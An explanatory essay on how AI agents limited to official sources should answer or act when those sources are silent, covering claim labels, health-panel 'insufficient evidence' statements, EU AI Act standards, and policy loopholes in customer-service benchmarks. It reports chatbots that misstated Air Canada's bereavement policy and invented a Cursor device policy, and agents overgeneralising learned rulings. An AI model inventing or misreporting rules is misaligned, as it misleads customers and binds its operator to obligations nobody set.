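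Reviewers will probably disagree most about background knowledge. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a reader adds the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Someone who knows the films may not notice that the passage never mentions a trilogy. An operator can reduce these disagreements by writing down what reviewers may assume, such as arithmetic, the calendar and the ordinary meanings of words.

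When the agent writes "We found no rule on balconies," it should list the documents it searched and the date of the search. The statement needs no label because it reports a search.

The labels are untested, so an operator should have two people label the same hundred claims separately and rewrite the definitions wherever the two people disagree. Confusing "stated" with "follows" does little harm, but marking an analogy as "follows from the source" is much worse because it presents the agent's prediction as the authority's rule.

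If the balcony claim carries that label, the resident might give up her battery, and her landlord might quote the "rule" to other tenants. Clicking the link might not correct the mistake, because it leads to a genuine official page that forbids batteries in the room next to her balcony. If the agent had instead reasoned from the garage rule that balcony batteries are allowed, an installer could rely on that answer to fit them on every balcony in the building.

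An agent's tone is a poor substitute for labels. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but the unhedged answers were still wrong too often for a reader to trust them on that basis. It would be safer for a separate check, like the sufficiency check described earlier, to assign the labels.

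### When an authority publishes its own gap

An authority can make the agent's job easier by stating what it doesn't know. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that assesses screening and other preventive care for people without symptoms, does this routinely. It grades a service from A to D if it is at least moderately certain about the net benefit. Otherwise, it issues an "I statement", a conclusion that the evidence is insufficient to weigh the benefits against the harms.

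The Task Force gives a service a D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, and it tells clinicians to discourage its use. With an I statement, by contrast, the Task Force recommends neither for nor against the service. If a clinician offers a service that has an I statement, patients should understand the uncertainty.

The National Academies' *Closing Evidence Gaps in Clinical Prevention* (2022) reproduces the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's I statement on using electronic cigarettes to quit smoking. The Task Force found too little evidence to judge them and recommended that clinicians direct smokers to other methods with proven effectiveness and established safety.

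If a smoker asks an agent limited to Task Force documents whether he should vape to help him quit, the agent should tell him that the Task Force found the evidence insufficient, when it reached that conclusion and for which patients, and that it recommends proven methods instead. All of this is "stated in the source", even though the question remains open. "The Task Force does not recommend e-cigarettes for quitting" would be literally true, but he would probably take it as advice against them. Such misleading wording fails the test under Rashkin and colleagues' rules. "The Task Force found no proof of harm" would mislead him in the other direction.

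The date matters because new evidence can appear after the panel reaches its conclusion. According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), the Task Force's meeting in November 2026 was its first to take up recommendations since March 2025. An older I statement may mean only that the panel has not yet considered newer trials.

According to the National Academies report, some bodies make recommendations without sufficient evidence, so an agent that may also read other bodies' guidelines could find a recommendation on the same service. It should then give both positions and name the body behind each, so that readers don't think the recommendation settles the question the Task Force left open.

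An archived list, *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) Insufficient Evidence (I) Statements*, also describes the research that would help close each gap. A fire authority's note on balconies could likewise name the tests the authority needs before it can decide.

### How readers respond to citations, doubt and refusals

Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations don't support it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references to AI-generated search answers increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answers, whether or not the references were valid. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked their own questions, and even citations picked at random from earlier queries increased their trust. Participants who checked the citations reported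 lower trust, perhaps because doubtful people are more likely to check.

An agent can state the official rule in one sentence, with the link, and give its inference in another. It should not attach a link directly to an inference, because readers may take the link as proof.

General signs of doubt tend to lower trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence text in orange for some participants, and in some versions also highlighted high-confidence text in green. Highlighting lowered trust whether the confidence it showed was high or low. But every highlighted version contained some orange, so the experiment can't show the effect of green alone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

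The effect can also be small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice and rated their confidence in them at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Adding an explanation made no difference.

A flagged answer should help the reader judge each claim separately, rather than trust the whole answer more or less. The resident should believe the bedroom rule and be less sure about the balcony inference. None of these experiments tested whether labels on individual claims can achieve that.

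Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. The study had 599 people rate 18 AI responses each. Everyone saw correct and false answers, and most also saw refusals.

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason (out of 5) | Satisfaction with a reason (out of 5) |
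|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reason given for refusing was a short clause, such as that the AI could not find enough relevant information. Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller gain with four refusals could be due to chance. Refusing some questions did not lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

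The participants hadn't chosen the questions and had nothing at stake. A resident about to spend thousands on a battery may value an honest refusal more than the participants did. But an operator that judges its agent by satisfaction ratings could easily end up rewarding it for guessing.

### Do warnings become routine?

Flags help only if readers notice them, and the evidence on generic warnings is discouraging. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people wrote about their political opinions with an AI's help. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed how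 people saw an AI that flattered its users, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice.

Neither study tested warnings about factual errors, and flattery may work on people even when they recognise it. There is also less evidence that repetition is to blame. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that readers get used to disclaimers, but the study had only 52 participants and found no significant effect of the disclaimer's position. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the measure can't have been very reliable.

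People seem to want more specific warnings. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 and had them highlight wording they liked or disliked. "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" received about 1.5. Some respondents also wanted to know how to check an answer. Kelley and colleagues recommend clear advice on checking instead of vague, repeated warnings, though people may like such advice without following it. Of the 890 people who described their checking habits, 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, which won't help with an inference that looks official.

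According to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), some users in an early pilot of GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because of the GOV.UK brand.

The version of GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app now opens with three screens, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). They explain what the assistant covers, warn that AI can make mistakes and encourage people to check the sources, and explain how the service uses their data. Users said the assistant felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot, and the designers wanted to avoid overstating what it could do.

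The opening screens are useful, but users can't learn from them which later answers to doubt. The designers also don't report measuring whether the screens make people check more often.

A flag on one claim gives readers information that a standing warning doesn't, as long as most claims are unflagged. The Icelandic archive's disclaimer appeared on so many answers that readers learned little from it about any of them. To keep flags rare, an agent could give claims "stated in the source" only a link and use written labels for the rest.

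The operator should then test what readers understand. It could show the balcony answer to some residents with labels and to others without, then ask them all, "Has the fire authority made a rule about balconies?" If a third of those who saw the labels still answered yes, the labels would need rewriting, even if people liked them.

### A flagged answer to the balcony question

Suppose the agent has read the whole rulebook, the rules give smoke as the reason for banning batteries from bedrooms, and the operator's promise to users allows labelled inferences. It might reply:

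> We found no rule about balconies in the fire authority's battery rules, but this does not mean that you may put a battery on yours. On 4 December 2026 we read the whole March 2026 edition and looked for "balcony", "veranda", "terrace" and "loggia". We do not have the authority's drafts or letters. The nearest rules ban batteries in bedrooms, because smoke could overcome people in their sleep (section 4), and allow them in a garage if a fire-resisting wall separates it from your home (section 2). All the examples in the rules are houses, so the authority probably did not consider flats with balconies. We infer by analogy, not from an official rule, that it may be worried about smoke there too, because only a glass door separates your balcony from your bedroom. We suggest that you wait for the authority's answer before you install the battery, because only the authority can tell you whether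 its rules allow this. You can call its home safety team on the number below, and it would help to tell them which battery you have and that the door is glass.

The section numbers would link to the official text. The answer includes the evidence for its explanation of the gap, so the resident can ignore the explanation if she knows that the authority is drafting a chapter on flats. If the operator had promised only official statements, the agent would leave out the inference, and the rest of the answer would still be useful.

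If the agent replied only "I'm unable to answer that question," the wording that Nahar and colleagues used, the resident couldn't tell whether the rules omit balconies, the search failed or the operator had blocked the topic. She wouldn't learn about the bedroom rule or that the glass door might matter, and she might not think to call the authority. Adding "because I couldn't find enough information" would tell her that the topic wasn't blocked, but little else.

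The flagged answer is much longer, and some residents will read only the beginning. The opening therefore has to state both that the agent found no rule and that this does not mean they have permission.

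## What should an agent say when the standard it needs is not yet published?

An agent can sometimes tell why official sources don't answer a question, because the authority has announced a text but not finished it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards, most of which are still drafts.

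Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and its compliance agent may read only EU law, official guidance and standards. The company asks the agent how to meet the risk management requirement in Article 9 of the Act.

### How a harmonised standard works

A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into technical specifications. Recognised European bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For the AI Act, the bodies responsible are CEN and CENELEC, with their joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

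A finished standard has legal effect only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The company must still obey the law, and someone could still show that it hasn't. A company that uses another method has to prove for itself that the method is good enough.

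The European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies includes Article 9 among the requirements that these standards can cover, and limits the presumption to what a given standard, or part of one, covers.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get through the process. Its approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC expected the citation later in the year (*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). But on 30 July CEN-CENELEC already described it as the first harmonised standard for the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the citation to 14 October. An agent that relied on the official July page in August would have promised companies a presumption of conformity that didn't exist until the autumn.

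### What the EU had published by December 2026

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. At that point EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act.

| Text | Subject | Status |
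|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Draft |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18282, 18283 and 18284 | Cybersecurity, bias, datasets | In development |
| Commission guidelines | Which systems are high-risk | Draft issued in May 2026 |
| Commission guidelines | High-risk AI in regulated products | Due by 1 August 2027 |
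| Commission guidance and template | Monitoring systems after sale | Due by 2 September 2027 |

Counting published documents would mislead the company. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards in July 2026 and another 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, none of which gives a presumption of conformity under the Act.

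The delay also led the European Union to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

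An agent could read this regulation and still get the date wrong, because the first introductory paragraph describes the old timetable, under which every rule would apply by August 2027. The new dates don't appear until paragraph 40. If a search returned only the first passage, the agent could quote a current, official source for an outdated answer.

The date also depends on the company's product. If the company puts its software on the market before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards, a grace period may spare it the new obligations. The agent should ask about this before discussing deadlines.

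### What the agent can say from each source

The agent can give a fairly full answer from the Act itself. Article 9 requires a documented risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. The company has to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It has to take measures against those risks, test the system, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk or a method for choosing one.

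The risk management obligation comes from the Act and will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standard is ready. The most damaging error here would be to treat the lack of a standard as if it removed that obligation. A busy manager who is told, correctly, that "there is no standard on risk management yet" could easily conclude that there is nothing to do.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, has chapters on identifying hazards, estimating risk, testing, controlling risk and reviewing the remaining risk, and an annex on fundamental rights. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Waiting for the final standard is therefore unlikely to give the company a limit on how many qualified applicants its software may wrongly reject. The company will have to set and defend that limit itself.

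According to its cover, the draft may change without notice and nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. If the company told customers that it "complies with the European standard on AI risk management", the claim would be false even if the company had followed every clause of the draft.

Parts of the draft may no longer match related work. It relies on a companion document, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, but by July the Luxembourg list gave each subject its own part and left only logging in part 1. An agent that followed the draft's reference could send the company to a document that lacks the material the company needs.

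On the other hand, the draft may be closer to the first edition than drafts usually are. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip its final vote if national members approve it at the enquiry stage, when they and other interested parties comment on the draft. The committee would then deal with the comments in a second edition, which may follow quickly.

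Commission guidance helps with the earlier question of whether the software is high-risk. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes the May guidelines as the Commission's interpretation, with examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. Such guidelines are useful evidence of how regulators will read the law, but they don't bind the courts, and these were a draft. They also don't explain how to manage the risks of a high-risk system.

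International standards are the easiest source to misjudge. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk, and Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) records that the European bodies adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. The Commission has not cited it under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, even though the company could find it published as a European standard on the right subject. According to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2024), JTC 21 also declined to write its own risk management standard jointly with the international bodies because of the "specificities of the European context". The international text can still give the company's engineers a reasonable starting point.

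| Source | Standing for Article 9 in December 2026 | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Law, applying to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 | Assuming that nothing is due until a standard exists |
| EN 18286 | Cited, but for quality management | Extending its presumption to Article 9 |
| prEN 18228 | Draft with no legal effect | Claiming compliance with a European standard |
| Draft Commission guidelines | Provisional interpretation | Treating an example as a binding ruling |
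| EN ISO/IEC 23894 | Published, voluntary and uncited | Assuming that "EN" means harmonised |

The claim labels in the previous section don't prevent these errors. "Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk" would correctly carry the label "stated in the source", even though the source is a draft. The agent needs to show the status of the source as well as the support for the claim.

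An operator shouldn't leave the model to work out that standing from the documents. Even people who curate legal material get it wrong. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, mapped the links between the AI Act and the laws around it, 14 instruments in all, and found six wrong article numbers and three links with the wrong legal description by reconstructing each link from the other end. An operator can check standards in a similar way. If a standard's annex links it to Article 9, the operator should confirm that the Official Journal cites that edition of the standard under the AI Act.

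### Three policies for the agent

The operator could have the agent abstain until the Commission cites a standard on risk management. The agent would then not rely on a text that later changes, but waiting would delay the company. About eleven months passed between the planned opening of the enquiry on EN 18286 and its citation. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry for prEN 18228, shows that the German enquiry opened on 11 September 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the standard in about August 2027. One earlier standard is a weak basis for a forecast, and this one could easily take longer.

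Suppose the company needs nine months to set up its risk management. If it waits until August 2027, it will finish in May 2028, five months after the requirement starts to apply. If it starts now, it will finish in September 2027, with nearly three months to make changes once the standard appears.

If the agent answers from the Act alone, it tells the company only what is binding law, and the company can start now by listing the ways its software might harm applicants, assigning people to the work, and testing. But the company has to invent its own method and paperwork, and may have to redo some of both when the standard is published. It also can't use the work a committee of specialists has done on the same problem over several years.

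Including the draft, labeled as a draft, gives the company more to plan with. But some of the draft may change, and the label may get lost when someone copies the answer into a slide. The operator also has to keep track of the draft, which would be unnecessary if the agent used only the Act.

The third policy seems best to me for a company planning a year ahead, provided the agent gives the Act's requirements first and keeps the draft separate. An operator that can't keep the draft's status up to date should use the Act alone. There is little reason to abstain altogether, because the agent can answer much of the question from the law. For the rest, it can say definitely that no standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with Article 9.

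The agent might reply:

> If your software is high-risk, Article 9 of the AI Act will apply to it from 2 December 2027, unless it is on sale by then and you don't significantly change its design. You will need a documented process for finding, reducing and reviewing risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, which you can start on now. No standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with Article 9, including EN ISO/IEC 23894, which is already published. A draft, prEN 18228, would require you to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. It has no legal force and may change, so you can use it for planning but not to claim compliance with a European standard. We checked the Official Journal and the drafts on 5 December 2026. After 5 March 2027, you would need to ask us again before relying on what we say here about standards.

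### When the standard exists but the company must buy it

Even after a standard is published, the agent may not have access to its text. The company also has to meet the Act's quality management requirement, which EN 18286 covers, but that standard is for sale, as its catalogue entry shows (iTeh, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). DIN charges at least €173.40 even for the draft standard on risk management.

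That is little money for a company facing months of compliance work, and the agent should say that the purchase is probably worthwhile. The licence may be a bigger obstacle than the price. The draft's cover reserves all rights of exploitation, and the Slovenian edition forbids copying any part of it, so a company that buys a copy for its engineers shouldn't assume that it may load the file into an AI system.

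Without the full text, the agent can still use the free sample of prEN 18228, which includes the contents list, the scope and some definitions. From these it can tell the company that the draft deals with foreseeable misuse and has a separate procedure for judging the overall remaining risk, but it can't say what that procedure is. A language model could write a convincing version by drawing on the heading and other standards, and the company couldn't tell that it was invented without buying the document.

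The EU's highest court has weakened the case for keeping such texts behind a paywall. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because people need to find out what the law requires of them.

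The judgment concerned a request for documents that the Commission held. It did not make every standard free to download, and the Court did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, later challenged the Commission in the General Court over access to standards that contain their material. Sellers still charge for the AI standards. The dispute now also covers how standards are drafted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, called for more openness in that process.

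The judgment allows the company to ask the Commission for access to EN 18286 instead of buying it, and the agent should mention both options. The Court's reasoning is harder to apply to prEN 18228, because a draft doesn't yet have the legal effects on which the Court relied. In either case, the agent should say that the text exists but that it hasn't read the text. If the agent said "We found no standard", the company wouldn't know to look for a document it could get that afternoon.

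### Why these answers need an expiry date

Suppose the company had asked its question on 1 July 2026. A careful agent reading the law in force would have correctly said that Article 9 would apply in a month, that no standard for the Act had been published, and that nothing gave a presumption of conformity. The first statement became wrong on 27 July, the second by the end of that month, and the third, at least for quality management, on 14 October. By then, a company that had saved the answer would have been working from three outdated statements.

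Stored sources cause the same problem when they go out of date. In June 2026, iTeh's catalogue correctly marked EN 18286 as "Not Published" and "Not Harmonized". If an operator had copied that page into the agent's corpus and not updated it, the agent would still be citing it in December.

The agent should date every claim that something doesn't exist, even if it leaves the rest of the answer undated, because these claims go out of date most easily. Any new issue of the Official Journal could make "no harmonised standard covers Article 9" false, whereas "the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026" will stay true.

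For now, it seems reasonable for such a claim to expire after three months, given how much changed between May and October. The operator should shorten that period when an important date is near. For example, an answer about AI in medical devices should expire no later than 1 August 2027, when the Commission's guidelines on regulated products are due.

The operator needs triggers as well as an expiry date, because the Commission could cite the standard the day after the agent answers. A trigger is an event that makes the agent check again at once. For this question, the triggers would include a new citation under the AI Act, an amendment to the Act, final Commission guidelines, and any new or withdrawn edition of prEN 18228. DIN has already withdrawn one edition, the English-only June version of its *AI Risk Management* (2026), and now lists one in German and English. The company can also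 trigger a recheck by redesigning its software or selling it for a new use. If the triggers miss a change, the agent still checks again when the answer expires.

When the agent rechecks, it should name both the newest edition of a standard and the edition the Commission has cited, if they differ, rather than simply switch to the newest. Only the cited edition gives a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 plans to start on the next versions as soon as it publishes the first ones, so for a while the newest edition may be technically better but have no legal effect yet.

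Rechecking is of little use if the company never hears the result. By the time the agent rechecks, the company may have copied the December answer into a project plan and stopped asking. The operator should record who received each dated answer. Then, if the Commission cites a risk management standard in August 2027, the agent can tell the company that week, while there is still time to change the plan.

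## What should an agent do when it must act and the rules do not cover the case?

The compliance agent only gives advice, and the company can check that advice before relying on it. Other agents issue refunds, change bookings or approve requests. When their rules do not cover a case, declining to decide also has consequences. If an agent sets a refund request aside and the returns deadline passes, the customer loses her money just as if the agent had refused.

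Actions are also harder to take back than words. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing business agents, points out that people can ignore or correct a text, whereas an action can change a record or create an obligation.

That obligation usually falls on the agent's owner. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national laws from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. Countries can add a clause that stops a customer from relying on an action the business could not reasonably have expected, if she knew or should have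 known that the business did not expect it. But a customer who receives a plausible refund offer would rarely know that. An agent that makes up a rule to settle one case may therefore commit its owner to honouring it.

### A misreported rule and an invented one

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which said that the policy did not apply once travel was complete. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

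In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply. The correct rule was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

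The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, so the chatbot had not changed the airline's policy. But the airline still paid the discount that its policy excluded.

In that case, the airline had a clear rule that covered the question, but the chatbot misreported it. The link to the right page did not protect the airline, but checking the reply against that page before sending it would have exposed the mistake.

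*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a case from April 2025 that no rule covered. Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, had begun logging people out when they switched devices. When customers contacted support, an AI bot called "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the bot wrote that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription". The company had no such policy. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and a cofounder, Michael Truell, apologised. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies. The logouts appear to have come from a bug that affected slow connections.

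These customers wanted to know why the software kept logging them out, and the answer could not have been in any policy document. The bot could have replied that it had found no limit on devices, that the logouts might be a fault, and that it had passed the report to an engineer.

An operator could have stopped both replies with software that blocks any statement of policy unless a passage supports it. Air Canada's agent could then have quoted the rule, while Cursor's would have had to hand the problem to someone.

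### When the written policy is at fault

An agent can also fail a test because its policy allows more than one answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) studies τ²-bench, a test in which a model plays a customer service agent with a written policy and tools for changing bookings or orders. Each task has one approved outcome, and a model that produces any other outcome fails.

Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline's policy and 2 in the shop's. A loophole is a point where the policy is silent or ambiguous enough that a competent agent could justify more than one action.

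| Type of gap | What is missing | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy does not address the situation | May a passenger cancel and rebook to get a change that the policy forbids? | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case | The policy covers the topic but not this boundary | Does a delayed passenger who keeps her booking get compensation? | 6 |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something undefined | When do "the last 24 hours" start? | 4 |
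| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but the policy does not specify whether one may follow another | Does an upgraded ticket get the new cabin's baggage allowance? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give opposite instructions | None that counted as a loophole | 0 |

A gap between two of the airline's rules led to opposite approved answers in two tasks. The airline forbids flight changes on its cheapest tickets, called basic economy, but lets every passenger change cabin. The policy does not cover whether a passenger who upgrades may then change the flight. In one task, the approved answer was to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. In the other, it was to refuse, and agents that tried to do both failed.

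The customers' situations were not identical, since the first had said he was willing to upgrade. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since revised both tasks so that one customer asks for the upgrade and the other refuses it, but it did not change the policy. Cao suggests adding a sentence that tells agents not to propose an upgrade to get around the restriction unless the customer asks for it. That would produce both revised answers, but reconciling them requires a rule that the agents never saw.

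Another task concerned a passenger with a delayed flight. The policy lets an agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The answer key required a $150 certificate with no change to the booking. GPT-5 failed all four of its attempts. In three it withheld the certificate. In the fourth it changed the flights first, as a strict reading of the clause requires, and then issued the $150 certificate. Sierra later reversed the answer, so withholding the certificate is now correct.

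Cao ran three models on every task four times. Seven of the 50 airline tasks involved a loophole.

| Model | Passed, tasks with a loophole | Passed, other airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43% | 48% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 36% | 41% |

Leaving out the seven tasks raises GPT-5's airline score from 60.0% to 64.5%. Some of the errors the benchmark attributes to agents therefore come from faults in the written policy. But the models also made ordinary mistakes on these tasks. Several of Kimi's attempts ended in repeated tool errors, and Mistral twice believed a customer who falsely claimed gold membership. With only seven tasks, the small gaps for Kimi and Mistral could be chance.

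The shop's two loopholes didn't affect any results because its software closed them. For example, once an agent has modified an order, the system rejects any further change. When it is hard to get a policy rewritten, an operator can sometimes close its loopholes in software too.

Before blaming the model for a failed case, an operator could have two experienced employees decide the case separately using the same policy. If they disagree, the policy probably needs another sentence. The operator can also look for gaps before any case fails. Cao found all 17 loopholes by reading the policies before looking at what any agent had done. Cao asked whether each clause covers the situation, handles the boundaries and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it depends on unstated assumptions.

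### Learning the intended rule from corrections

An agent can also learn what its organisation meant. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this in test runs before launch. A developer marks each case as right or wrong and explains what the agent should have done. A second model compares this feedback with the transcript and updates a set of notes. Each note covers one kind of action, such as cancelling an insured booking, and lists the conditions for taking it. The agent looks up the relevant notes during later conversations.

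The experiment tested this on airline and shop tasks from the same family of benchmarks, in cases where the written policy and the answer key disagreed. After each correction, the agent immediately faced three variants of the case: one simpler, one with a different customer and one harder.

| Model and setting | Variants passed without notes | Variants passed with PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 74% |
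| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shop | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 47% | 78% |

When people wrote the clarification themselves, Gemini passed 90% of the airline variants, so PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap. Gemini was less consistent with PolicyBank, passing all four attempts at a variant 48% of the time, compared with 87% with the human clarification. The results depended heavily on the developer's explanations. With only right-or-wrong marks, Gemini passed 31% of the variants and never passed all four attempts at any of them.

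One correction made the note too broad. The airline's insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but according to feedback on one case, the agent should have accepted a different reason. After the note was revised, the agent let a customer cancel who had simply chosen not to travel. A further correction limited the note to unforeseen reasons. The mistake did no harm in a test, but a live agent would have kept paying refunds until somebody noticed.

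It is also unclear who decides what the organisation wants. Choi and colleagues treated the benchmark's answer key as the true requirement. Cao judged the key wrong in the insurance case because no reading of the policy allowed that cancellation. PolicyBank learns mistaken rulings as readily as sound ones. It also taught agents to compensate delayed passengers who keep their bookings, which is the opposite of Sierra's revised answer.

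Whoever owns the policy should therefore supply the corrections and add them to the written policy, since customers and staff can't read an agent's notes.

### Asking first and recording the answer

*DoubleAgents*, a system that Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for organising seminars by email, asks for guidance before acting, whereas PolicyBank corrects an agent afterwards. When a speaker replies, the agent checks whether the organiser's written policies cover the message. If they don't, it stops and asks the organiser, then turns the answer into a new policy.

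The detector judged whether a policy covered the message correctly in 93% of 100 test messages. Its accuracy was 88% without access to the policies and 79% with neither policies nor examples. These figures combine missed cases with needless questions. An operator would want to measure the two separately, because a missed case could lead to a wrong refund, while a needless question wastes a minute.

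Ten people used the system in simulations on two consecutive days, and their reported reliance on it rose from 4.9 to 5.75 out of 7. They were still much more comfortable letting it draft emails (nearly 6.8) than letting it send them unapproved (about 4.3). Two organisers then used it to invite real speakers to three events, approving every action. The studies were small and all concerned scheduling, so they are weak evidence about refunds.

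*DoubleAgents* can also apply a ruling too broadly. In the paper's main example, a speaker asks to present by Zoom and the organiser types, "Zoom is allowed." The system records a rule that speakers may use Zoom if they ask, so the next speaker who asks gets permission without the organiser hearing about it. The organiser may have meant to allow it only once. In another version, the organiser prefers the speaker to come in person because the audience may be large, but the system records only that remote talks are not preferred. An agent following that rule would also discourage a remote talk to ten people.

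An agent that applies an old ruling to a new case is reasoning by analogy, so it needs to know the purpose of the ruling. The record of each ruling should include the facts, the reason, the date and who decided. When the ruling is made, the agent could also ask how widely it applies, for example, "Should I allow this for every speaker, or only for those who can't travel?"

### Four default rules and one refund request

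An agent will keep meeting new cases however much it learns, so the operator has to choose how it handles them. It could refuse, take only reversible steps, follow the nearest rule, or escalate. Sure recommends several of these responses for unclear policies but gives no data on them, and no experiment seems to have compared them directly.

Cao's results suggest that always being cautious is not enough. Kimi, the most cautious of the three models, passed seven of its eight attempts at two tasks where the approved answer was to refuse or hand the case to a person, but none of its four attempts at the task where the approved answer was to upgrade the ticket and change the flight.

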